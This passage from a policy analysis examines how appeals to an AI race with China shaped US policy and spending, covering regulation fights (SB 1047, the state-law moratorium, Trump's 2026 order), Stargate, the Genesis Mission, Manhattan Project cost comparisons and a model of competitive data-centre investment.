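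The five-year plan includes a national computing network, which is easy to mistake for such a move. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explained for DigiChina that local governments had built many data centres without enough regard for demand, and that the network would send work to those with spare capacity. This helps with running AI services around the country but is much less useful for training one enormous model, because the chips are too far apart. The planners' interest in "ultra-large" clusters is more relevant, and it would be a warning sign if the state built one and reserved it for a single project.

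Beijing could also force its AI companies to stop competing. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) calls their rivalry brutal. The companies duplicate one another's work and compete for the same engineers. A government that thought AGI was close and decisive would have good reason to merge the best teams, or at least make them share their methods.

A sudden halt in Chinese AI publishing would also be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. If DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba all stopped releasing models and papers within a few months, and their best-known researchers stopped appearing at conferences, foreign governments could draw a similar conclusion. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still did not see the secrecy and technology controls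 of the nuclear arms race.

China's chip purchases are the best test so far of whether it is racing to AGI. A government that expected AGI within two or three years and believed that computing power would decide the winner would buy every advanced chip it could get. In 2025 Chinese officials instead discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20, and in 2026 they held up the first imports of the much more powerful H200. They accepted a shortage now to build up China's own chip industry. That choice is sensible if China is preparing for decades of competition, but would be very strange if it were trying to win a race to AGI in the next few years. If Beijing began to buy foreign chips without limit and send them to one laboratory, that would be much better evidence of a race than any speech about superintelligence.

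## The 2025 AI Action Plan and the fight over regulation

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treated domestic regulation as one of the main reasons the United States might lose the race. Technology companies had made the same argument for years against antitrust action, state safety laws and copyright claims, and presidents have been more receptive to it than legislatures.

### What the plan meant by winning

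The cover of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) bears the words "Winning the Race." Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio signed its introduction, which compares the contest to the space race. For them, winning meant having the most powerful systems and the largest AI ecosystem, and persuading allies to build on American technology. The plan never mentions AGI, which the USCC had made the goal eight months earlier. The words "China" and "Chinese" appear only five times outside the table of contents.

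Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, objected that without knowing where the race is going "it will be hard to say when we've won". But The Hill reported that outside observers generally didn't think the White House was exaggerating the race or the importance of winning it.

The White House used the race most directly to argue for deregulation. To keep America's lead, it wrote, companies must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape". It told agencies to look for rules that held AI back and ordered a review of investigations that the Federal Trade Commission had opened under Biden. It also told budget officials to limit AI funding for states whose rules might make the money less effective. It wanted faster permits for data centres because China was building power stations and transmission lines much faster. It also wanted to increase exports of complete packages of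 American chips, models and software.

The plan supported some rules. It called for institutions that receive federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, with enforcement instead of voluntary promises. It also called for government tests of whether leading models could help people make weapons. It attributed slow adoption in fields such as health care partly to a lack of clear standards for managing risk, which is a reason to set such standards.

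### What OpenAI asked for

The White House had invited suggestions for the plan and received more than 10,000. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, submitted the company's. Lehane (2025) used the words "China", "Chinese", "CCP" (Chinese Communist Party) and "PRC" (People's Republic of China) a total of 36 times in 15 pages.

| Part of OpenAI's submission | Mentions of China | Main request | What the Action Plan did |
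|---|---|---|---|
| Cover letter | 19 | All of those below | |
| State laws | 1 | Shield companies that cooperate with the federal government from state rules on the most advanced models | Steer federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules |
| Export controls | 10 | Keep advanced chips from China and sell American AI to most other countries | Promote exports to allies and enforce chip controls more strictly |
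| Copyright | 4 | Preserve companies' ability to train on copyrighted works | Nothing |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Faster permits, tax credits, loans and guaranteed purchases | Faster permits and access to federal land |
| Government use of AI | 0 | Quicker security approval and purchasing | Simpler purchasing and wider access for federal staff |

More than half of the mentions of China are in the cover letter, the part officials were most likely to read. Lehane argued there that state laws helped China because states could enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. China appears only once in the detailed section on state laws, as a source of industrial espionage.

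Lehane's most dramatic appeal to the race came in the section on copyright. American companies were relying on fair use, a doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. Lehane expected Chinese developers to train on whatever they liked, and warned that if American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". OpenAI had an immediate interest in this claim because the New York Times and several authors were suing it. The claim also holds only if companies without fair use would have to go without the data, and many could pay for it. Anthropic agreed later in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion for having used pirated books, and it was still among the leading AI companies a year later.

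Trump repeated the argument in his speech launching the plan, but the plan made no recommendation on copyright, which left the question to the courts. OpenAI got some of what it wanted on permits and state laws. That doesn't prove OpenAI influenced the plan, because Trump had rescinded Biden's order on AI and begun to loosen energy rules weeks before Lehane wrote.

### From Facebook to SB 1047

Mark Zuckerberg prepared a version of the argument for April 2018, when senators questioned him about Facebook's handling of personal data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes his notes. If a senator raised breaking up Facebook, he could reply that American technology companies were a "key asset for America" and that a break-up would strengthen Chinese ones. In 2020, during Trump's first term, the government sued to make the company sell Instagram and WhatsApp. The government lost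 in 2025, when a judge found that the company faced too much competition to be a monopoly, much of it from TikTok, which a Chinese company had built.

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill about AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to follow a written safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued them over disasters such as mass deaths or damage of at least $500 million. OpenAI told the bill's author, Scott Wiener, that the federal government should handle such risks as a matter of national security, and that a single set of federal rules would help America lead. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and several Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill.

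Much of their case was unrelated to China. They warned that start-ups would leave California, and that developers would stop releasing models for anyone to download if they could be held responsible for how other people used them. Anthropic, which had obtained amendments, thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them, so it could miss a dangerous small model. The risk of losing to China was not his stated reason. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but does not require the audits that SB 1047 would have required.

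### The moratorium on state laws

Congress had meanwhile considered blocking such laws. On 22 May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. Supporters warned that without this moratorium the United States would lose to China. Two weeks earlier, Senator Ted Cruz had held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". When he announced it, he said that the way to beat China was to innovate faster, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". In the Senate he rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money for broadband.

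On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed ban on state AI regulation from the bill. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Cruz, who had backed the ban, voted to remove it after a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn fell apart. But many Republican governors and attorneys general from both parties had campaigned against the ban, and the prospect of losing to China did not keep the Republican majority united. Blackburn cared more about protecting children online and musicians in Tennessee, whose voices AI can imitate.

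Supporters failed again late in 2025, when they tried to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill. Trump then acted without Congress, signing an order in December that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* treats it as a forerunner of the order he signed the following June. But an executive order can't cancel a state law, and Lehane had acknowledged in a footnote that overriding state laws would take an act of Congress. Later in December 2025, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, a safety law similar to California's.

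### The order Trump postponed

By the spring of 2026 the administration itself wanted some oversight of AI. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos was so good at finding software flaws that in April the treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chair called an urgent meeting with the heads of Wall Street banks. Officials then spent weeks drafting an order that would invite developers to show the government their most powerful models before release. According to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI favoured the idea.

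On 21 May Trump called off the signing a few hours before the ceremony. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, explaining that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*, Associated Press). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has cited the postponement as a decision justified by appeal to the race.

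That was Trump's public reason, but journalists heard others. The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* repeats reports that Sacks, who had left his White House job in March, called Trump that morning to warn that the order would hurt America in the race. The night before, Sacks had worried that a voluntary review could later become compulsory. The Washington Post reported that Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had called too. Musk denied it, and Meta said that Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only afterwards, according to The Jakarta Post's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (2026). Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source as saying that the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) cites some sources who said that several chief executives couldn't attend.

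Trump signed the order on 2 June. Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) says its text is nearly identical to a draft leaked in May. The order gave federal agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). It also told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* stresses that the order disclaimed any power to require licences or permits for AI models. In the opening of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump credited America's lead partly to its refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

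*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR Group, identifies two notable changes from the May draft. The commerce secretary gained a role in the process, and the government would get a model up to 30 days before the developer released it to other trusted partners, down from 90. Some in the industry had asked for 14 days. Talk of the race therefore explains at most a twelve-day delay and a shorter review.

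The government soon became much less hesitant about slowing a company down. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company could not restore until 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice.

### Mutually assured deregulation

Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, asks whether deregulation would help a country in a race, leaving aside whether AI development is one. He calls the argument for deregulation the "Regulation Sacrifice" and sums it up as "win first, tidy up later". He argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if the resulting lead lasts, if safety rules cause serious delay, and if getting there first adds more to a country's security than hasty development takes away. He doubts all three assumptions.

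On the first point, Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field. In January 2024, the best American model was 9.3% ahead of the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. By February 2025 the lead had fallen to 1.7%. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year, even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI. The tests themselves explain part of this, since the gap has to shrink as both sides approach full marks. But Chinese models were still only months behind at the end of 2026, so Abiri's main point has held up.

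His evidence on delay is more mixed. China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, mostly to control content, so Sacks was wrong to assume in January 2025 that it would "obviously" not restrict its own companies. But those rules reportedly held back a chatbot by the search company Baidu for about six months, which shows that rules can slow a company down. Chinese regulators seem to have recognized this, because they dropped a plan to license every generative AI service in advance.

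Abiri answers that well-designed rules can speed companies up. His best example is the US Food and Drug Administration, whose typical review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress set deadlines and let the agency charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers. But ten months is a long time in AI. At the pace METR measured in 2026, the length of the tasks that models can complete would grow more than sixfold in that time. Abiri also cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors said that clear regulation would do most to help the market grow. He presents this as evidence about AI rules, but the survey was about the market for digital assets such as cryptocurrencies.

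On security, Abiri argues that deregulation makes cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, later makes biological weapons easier to develop, and eventually leads to AGI that nobody can control. Like Arbel and Tokson, he thinks a country that hurries also speeds up its rivals. If every country gives up safeguards to keep pace, all of them end up less safe, which is why the paper's title echoes mutual assured destruction.

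The alarm over Mythos supports him, since the model that frightened American banks was American. But the episode also shows that even a short lead can be useful. Anthropic limited access to Mythos, and trusted defenders could use it to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything as good. They needed a lead of only a few months. A rule that delays the model without giving defenders early access wastes that lead.

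### The case against more rules

Abiri argues against people who think speed matters more than any safety rule. Many opponents of particular bills claim only that the bill would do more harm than good. Lehane counted 781 AI bills introduced in the states by early March 2025. Most never become law, but a company that sells nationwide has to follow all those that do. For example, California generally gives developers 15 days to report serious safety incidents, and New York gives them 72 hours. A company can satisfy both by meeting the shorter deadline, but complying would be harder if states defined an incident differently or required incompatible tests.

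Compliance also costs small companies proportionally more. A law that costs $1 million a year to follow takes up 10% of the budget of a start-up that spends $10 million, but 0.01% for a company that spends $10 billion. Abiri concedes this. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs, and 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs. This objection is weaker against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which target the largest developers.

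The quality of Chinese models strengthens the companies' case. If American companies are six months ahead, a review that delays every new model by three months would halve that lead, unless their rivals face similar delays. Abiri treats short leads as a reason not to give up safety for speed, but someone who values a six-month lead could draw the opposite conclusion from the same figures. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who has advised a Senate committee, told Binkley and O'Brien that testing the most capable models before release was a "reasonable idea" but could greatly slow development if the government took too long.

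A federal safety law that replaced the state laws would end the conflicts between them while keeping AI regulated. The moratorium would have suspended state rules without replacing them, so people who wanted consistent rules had little reason to support it.

### Legislatures and campaign money

The race argument has been most successful where one person could decide. Trump revoked Biden's order, attacked state laws and postponed his own May order, all without a vote. These actions are weak evidence that the argument changed his mind, because he already disliked regulation. The moratorium failed twice in Congress, where its supporters had to win over people with other priorities. California and New York passed safety laws while the White House was warning them that such laws could make America lose the race. The laws were milder than their first drafts, but the companies' other objections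 may explain that as well as the race argument does.

AI investors then tried to influence who was elected to the legislatures. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI helped launch Leading the Future, a political action committee with more than $100 million to spend on elections. It promised to oppose policies that would let China gain superiority in AI. Meta set aside a reported $65 million for state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

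Early results were mixed. In the Illinois Democratic primaries in March 2026, Leading the Future backed Melissa Bean, who won, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost. In North Carolina, a group allied with Public First Action backed Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly kept her party's nomination.

These results are weak evidence of what voters think about the race with China, because the advertisements were mostly about other things. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature and was running for Congress. Its advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, whose software immigration officers use, although a Palantir co-founder was one of the committee's donors. The strategists who chose that message seem to have doubted that talk of a race with China would persuade Democratic voters in Manhattan.

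## Stargate and the Genesis Mission

On 21 January 2025, the day after his inauguration, President Trump appeared at the White House with three businessmen who planned to spend $500 billion on AI data centres in the United States through a venture called Stargate. Ten months later he signed an order comparing a new science programme, the Genesis Mission, to the Manhattan Project. Trump presented both as national efforts, although Stargate is a private investment and the Genesis Mission's yearly budget is too small to pay for one large data centre.

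### Whose $500 billion

The businessmen were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Masayoshi Son of SoftBank, a Japanese investment company. Their joint venture, Stargate, was to spend $100 billion immediately and the rest over four years, all on computing power for OpenAI. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, was the fourth backer. OpenAI promised that Stargate would secure American leadership in AI, and Trump said he wanted to keep the technology in the country because China was a competitor.

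None of the $500 billion was federal money, but Trump offered to use emergency declarations to help the partners build power plants quickly. The partners did not have most of the money either. Elon Musk said so within hours, and Altman denied it. SoftBank and OpenAI reportedly planned to put in $19 billion each, leaving most of the total to be borrowed or raised from others.

The first site, in Abilene, Texas, shows how the financing works. OpenAI rents computing power from Oracle, which supplies the chips and rents the buildings from a developer, Crusoe. Crusoe and its partners raised about $15 billion for the buildings, mostly through loans from JPMorgan. Everyone in this chain therefore depends on OpenAI paying its bills. OpenAI's contract with Oracle is reportedly worth $300 billion over about five years, or about $60 billion a year, while OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion.

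Construction in Abilene began in June 2024, seven months before the White House event. In March 2024, journalists had reported that OpenAI and Microsoft were planning a data centre called Stargate that could cost $100 billion. OpenAI was short of computing power for its hundreds of millions of users, so it would have wanted the data centres whatever China did. Trump's backing may have helped it find partners and get permits faster.

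By September 2025 OpenAI was using the first buildings in Abilene. That month it announced five more sites, bringing its total plans to nearly 7 gigawatts, about the output of seven large nuclear reactors, and more than $400 billion over three years. Banks then arranged $38 billion in loans for sites in Texas and Wisconsin. But much of this expansion came from OpenAI's separate deal with Oracle. The Wall Street Journal had reported in July that the joint venture had not completed any data-centre deals. In March 2026 Bloomberg reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped a plan to enlarge the Abilene site. The partners publish no joint accounts, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the $500 billion they have spent.

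### The Genesis order

Trump signed the Genesis order on 24 November 2025. The text, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), first says that America is in "a race for global technology dominance" in AI, then calls for "a historic national effort, comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The comparison has some historical basis, because the Department of Energy, which runs Genesis, and several of its 17 national laboratories grew out of the Manhattan Project.

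The department's main task under the order was to build a computing platform for scientists. The platform is meant to connect the laboratories' supercomputers, commercial cloud services, the government's scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories. An AI agent could, for example, propose a new material, simulate it on a supercomputer, have robots make and test it, and use the results to improve its next proposal.

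The energy secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 days to identify available computing power and 120 days to choose the first data and models. Within 270 days, by late August 2026, he was to "seek to demonstrate" the platform on at least one challenge, if Congress provided the money. Meeting these deadlines would require fast organisation but no scientific discovery.

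The Department of Energy published 26 challenges in February, according to Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026). In July the White House announced challenges for the whole government, including childhood cancer, the electricity grid and faster design of nuclear weapon components. The department had unveiled the platform by November, according to Wilkinson's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026).

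Companies supply much of the computing power. The Department of Energy's timeline (2026) lists one new machine in partnership with the chipmaker AMD and two with Oracle and Nvidia. The department had announced these partnerships in October 2025, a month before the order, so they did not depend on it.

### What Genesis has to spend

The order provided no money. In December 2025 the department announced $320 million for AI projects, mostly at its own laboratories (Zhang 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). In March 2026 it offered another $293 million to outside teams as well as its laboratories. Small awards were worth $500,000 to $750,000, and larger ones $6 million to $15 million over three years.

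The Department of Energy selected 278 of the more than 5,000 teams that applied, about one in 18, according to The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. Universities led 168 of the projects, government laboratories 87 and companies only 19, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest project will spend $60 million over three years using AI to design, license and run nuclear reactors, and its team has also raised more than $200 million from industry. In October the department added 12 larger awards, worth $159 million in total.

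The administration also announced much bigger figures. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) attributes the $5 billion to more than 15 agencies, but does not break it down or say how much is new. The contributions include datasets and research facilities that the government already had. The Department of Energy (2026) announced that companies and other partners had pledged more than $800 million by July. Industry's pledges reached $2.5 billion by November. Much of this is computing time and access to AI models. Such pledges are useful to scientists, but they may cost companies much less than their stated value, and they also introduce future customers to the companies' products.

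For the 2027 financial year, Trump asked Congress for $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office to oversee Genesis. He also proposed cutting $1.11 billion from the Energy Department's Office of Science, which funds most of the department's basic research. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) shows that combined science funding for the two offices and three smaller ones would have risen by only $116 million, or 1.4%. Biological and environmental research would have lost more than half its budget. The plan would therefore mostly have moved money from other science to Genesis.

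The $1.2 billion was to come from unspent infrastructure funds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026), but the House Appropriations Committee left it out of its bill. Wilkinson reports that both chambers rejected the request for the office, though a Senate committee's November draft would allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work elsewhere in the department. Darío Gil, who directs Genesis, said it was "limited by funding". He has disputed reports that his office is diverting research money to Genesis (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

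Gil had used the race with China to ask for more money. At a think-tank event in April, he warned that the United States must not fall behind in AI-assisted science and that it might be unable to recover from a rival's surprise breakthrough (Liu 2026, *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). Gil did not get the $1.2 billion, but his warning may have helped persuade the Senate committee to offer a smaller sum.

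It is too early to judge the science, because the department chose most of the projects only in July. The official goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. That will be hard to measure, since counting papers or patents would reward researchers for producing more of them, regardless of quality. According to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026), the department announced a programme in October to study how research is done. This might help it choose a better measure.

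### Is it the AGI programme?

A year before Trump's order, the USCC had proposed a Manhattan Project to reach AGI before China. Genesis has also been called a Manhattan Project and shares some of the likely participants, but it has a different goal. The order directs the government to apply AI to science and never mentions AGI. The USCC wanted AI companies to get large, multiyear contracts and first claim on the equipment they needed, whereas under Genesis the companies have mostly offered their services to the government.

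The department's language has since become grander. In July, Gil talked about what was possible when "AI and science advance together". By October, a few weeks after Trump and Xi agreed to call AI "super intelligence", the department was using that term for the same kind of work. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes one project that will build a "Super Intelligence" platform to manage underground heat and another that will train such models on the structure of RNA. These are specialised scientific tools, not systems that outperform people at nearly everything.

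A stronger reason to suspect a connection is that the order also calls for a "dramatic acceleration in AI development", and a government that owns large AI supercomputers and employs people who can use them could later redirect both to AGI. However, it would need far more money and the cooperation of the companies with the best models. Genesis has also spread its funds over 297 projects, an approach poorly suited to building one enormous system.

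Foreign governments may still take the order's opening at face value. Chinese hawks can quote a presidential order that promises technological dominance and invokes the atomic bomb, and the programme itself also helps to design nuclear weapons. The Manhattan Project comparison could therefore alarm China without giving the United States comparable resources.

### The three budgets compared

The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion in wartime dollars, or roughly $34 billion today. Its peak year is a better comparison for yearly budgets. The project took 0.4% of national output that year, or about $0.9 billion of the roughly $220 billion the US produced in 1944. Prices have since risen roughly fifteenfold by the GDP deflator, so that is about $14 billion today.

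The table's shares for 2025 and later are based on US GDP of $31 trillion in 2025 and $32 trillion in 2026. The Genesis budget is for 2027, but using that year's GDP would barely change the result.

| | One year's spending, in about today's dollars | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | $14 billion | 0.4% |
| Genesis, Senate committee's draft for 2027 | $0.47 billion | 0.0015% |
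| Genesis, if agencies spent the whole $5 billion in one year | $5 billion | 0.016% |
| Stargate, if its backers spent $500 billion evenly over four years | $125 billion | 0.4% |
| Capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, 2025 | $410 billion | 1.3% |

Genesis would need $128 billion a year, or 0.4% of a $32 trillion economy, to match the Manhattan Project's share. That is more than 270 times what the Senate committee offered. Stargate would match that share almost exactly if its backers spent the full amount on schedule. The four technology companies spent about three times that share in 2025, although their total includes warehouses and ordinary cloud computing as well as AI.

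These figures don't show who pays. Taxpayers funded the Manhattan Project and would have borne the loss if the bomb had failed. Shareholders and lenders pay for private data centres, and they must be convinced that customers will eventually cover the cost. Genesis combines public grants and laboratories with private computing power, so its cost to taxpayers is smaller than the value of everything its scientists use.

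Ownership also differs. The government owned the wartime factories and the bombs they produced, but it does not own Stargate's data centres or OpenAI's models, and would have to buy access to them, regulate them or seize them. Ownership is less settled for Genesis. The order required the energy secretary to write policies on who owns and can license inventions, including inventions from AI-directed experiments. If a company's model and a public laboratory's data together produce a valuable drug, those policies will determine how much the public gets back.

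If AI earns less than investors expect, the companies' shareholders will lose money first, followed by their lenders. But the public could also lose money. A utility may build power lines and generators for a data centre that closes after five years, then recover the remaining cost from its other customers. Federal loans and guarantees would put taxpayers at risk more directly, which is why OpenAI's finance chief caused an uproar in November 2025 by suggesting a government guarantee for the company's borrowing.

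### AI Now's "arms race 2.0"

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that firms have used talk of a race with China since the mid-2010s to resist regulation, including a federal privacy law and the antitrust bills of 2022. In what the institute calls the "AI arms race 2.0", they also use it to obtain investment, subsidies and other public support. The institute traces this change to the Biden administration, which wanted to help the industry build data centres but attached conditions on matters such as clean energy and security. Trump then removed many of them. The institute fears that AI companies will come to seem too strategically important to be allowed to fail.

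The government has since offered the industry several kinds of help. On the day the Action Plan appeared, Trump ordered faster permits for large data centres and told the commerce secretary to offer financial support, which could include loans, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements. The Energy Department offered land at four of its sites, including Oak Ridge, where the Manhattan Project had enriched uranium. The Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's xAI. In November 2025 the government lent $1 billion to help restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, whose power Microsoft had agreed to buy.

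This record supports much of AI Now's argument, but using the race to seek public support did not replace using it to oppose regulation. Companies were still citing China against state safety laws in 2025, and OpenAI asked for lighter rules and public support in the same document. The administration also hasn't gotten everything it wanted by invoking the race. Trump requested $3.5 billion to keep old power plants open and add capacity, but the House committee rejected both that request and the AI office.

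AI Now's claim that Stargate "arguably cements monopoly dominance by a cartel of US-based firms" is less convincing. Two of the four original backers, SoftBank and MGX, are foreign. The deal also helped Oracle, a small cloud provider compared with Amazon and Microsoft, and ended Microsoft's position as OpenAI's exclusive provider. Stargate concentrates a great deal of computing power at OpenAI, which may be a good reason for regulators to examine it, but OpenAI's rivals are building their own data centres.

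### Public investment without a race

Governments had good reasons to pay for energy and research long before anyone talked about an AI race. Companies fund less basic research than would be worthwhile for society because others can use the results too. Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, told Liu that the National Science Foundation had for decades supported research that led to today's AI systems. Scientific datasets and supercomputers can also serve thousands of researchers who could not afford their own.

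The case for public investment in electricity is similar. A long transmission line can make power cheaper and more reliable across several states, but one company has little reason to build it for everyone else. Factories, homes and electric cars will need more power even if demand for AI grows less than expected. Public loans can make sense for new kinds of power plants that private lenders consider too risky.

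This reasoning supports Genesis grants whose results other scientists can use, but not cutting other science to pay for them. Ramzanali welcomed the $293 million but worried that Trump also wanted to cut the National Science Foundation's budget by 55%, from about $8.8 billion to $4 billion. There is also little reason to subsidise a data centre that a profitable company would build anyway. The owner of the Three Mile Island reactor announced its restart, with Microsoft as the customer for 20 years, more than a year before getting the federal loan.

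Policy also depends on which race officials have in mind. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who wrote the 2018 study of China's AI plan, told Liu that the competition was mainly about spreading AI through the economy. A race of that kind would favour broad spending on skills, infrastructure and links between universities and industry, much of which a government might want even without a competitor.

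Gil answers that the country has no time to spare. Ordinary budgets grow slowly, and a sense of national emergency has sometimes made Congress act faster, as it did after Sputnik. In 2026, however, the House committee favoured ordinary science over the programme that promised to win a race. It gave the AI and quantum office no money and the Office of Science $8.53 billion, $1.39 billion more than Trump had requested.

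## What investors were told and what they priced in

Private companies pay for most AI data centres, so their executives have had to persuade shareholders and lenders that the spending makes sense. Several have argued that spending too little is riskier than spending too much. This can be true if one company will take most of the profits from AI. But then every competitor has the same reason to spend, and their combined spending can use up most of the profits they are competing for.

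### The argument for spending too much

Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company Alphabet, gave investors the best-known version of the argument for heavy spending in July 2024. "The risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing," he said on an earnings call, adding that Google could use any surplus data centres for something else.

Mark Zuckerberg tied the same argument to superintelligence. In September 2025 he told a podcast that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow was a bigger risk for Meta. On an earnings call that October he said Meta should "aggressively front-load" building computing capacity so that it would be ready if superintelligence came early. If it came late, Meta could use the capacity in its advertising business, and at worst would stop building for a while. Meta's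 shares fell 11% the next day, although the company had also reported a tax charge of nearly $16 billion, which reduced that quarter's profit.

Other executives gave more ordinary reasons. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said that month that she had expected supply to catch up with demand, but that demand was still growing. Andy Jassy said Amazon was selling new capacity as fast as it could add it.

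The four largest buyers, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, spent about $410 billion on capital expenditure in 2025. In February 2026, Amazon expected to spend about $200 billion that year, Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. Even at the low end, these three companies' plans totaled about $490 billion, more than all four had spent in 2025.

### Five companies and one prize

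A simple model shows when Pichai's argument holds. Suppose five companies are competing for $1 trillion in profits, only one can win, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. If each spends $100 billion, each has a 20% chance of winning. That chance is worth $200 billion, which leaves an expected profit of $100 billion after spending.

If one company doubles its spending while the others keep theirs the same, its chance rises to 33% and its expected profit to $133 billion. If it halves its spending instead, its chance falls to 11% and its expected profit to $61 billion, so underspending is the worse mistake. But all five companies can make the same calculation, and if they all double their spending, each is back to a 20% chance, with an expected profit of zero.

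The spending settles where no company can gain by changing its own budget. For a prize *V* and *n* equal rivals, each then spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*². With a prize of $1 trillion:

| Rivals | Each spends | All spend together | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $250 billion | $500 billion | $250 billion |
| 3 | $222 billion | $667 billion | $111 billion |
| 5 | $160 billion | $800 billion | $40 billion |
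| 10 | $90 billion | $900 billion | $10 billion |

With five rivals, the winner makes $840 billion and the other four lose $160 billion each. All five would be better off if they each halved their spending, since their chances of winning would stay the same, but none can safely cut its budget alone.

The result depends heavily on the companies believing that there will be a single winner. If the five companies will split half of the $1 trillion equally, whatever they spend, and compete only for the rest, each spends $80 billion and expects a profit of $120 billion. So if they wrongly believe that the winner takes everything, they spend twice as much as they should, and their suppliers profit from the extra spending.

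Pichai and Zuckerberg's point about reusing data centres pushes spending higher still. If a company expects to recover half of whatever it spends, it will spend $320 billion instead of $160 billion. A company with surplus computing power can probably use or sell it, but this would be much harder if five companies had surpluses at the same time.

The model assumes a fixed prize, although more computing power may produce better AI and larger profits for everyone. It also leaves out what customers pay during the race.

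### Aschenbrenner's fund

An investor who believes in the AI race doesn't have to guess who will win, because all the competitors buy chips and electricity. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had argued in *Situational Awareness* that the United States must reach superintelligence first, started a hedge fund of the same name in 2024. His backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe.

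The fund invested mostly in suppliers to the AI industry. Its public filings during 2025 listed Intel, the electricity producer Vistra, and Core Scientific, a Bitcoin miner that had begun leasing its sites for AI. These holdings closely match the prediction in his essays that power and chips would become the main limits on AI. The fund also reportedly bought a stake in Anthropic and bet against industries that AI might damage.

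The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47% after fees in the first half of the year, while the US stock market returned about 6%. By the end of 2025 its listed holdings came to more than $5 billion, counting the shares underlying its options.

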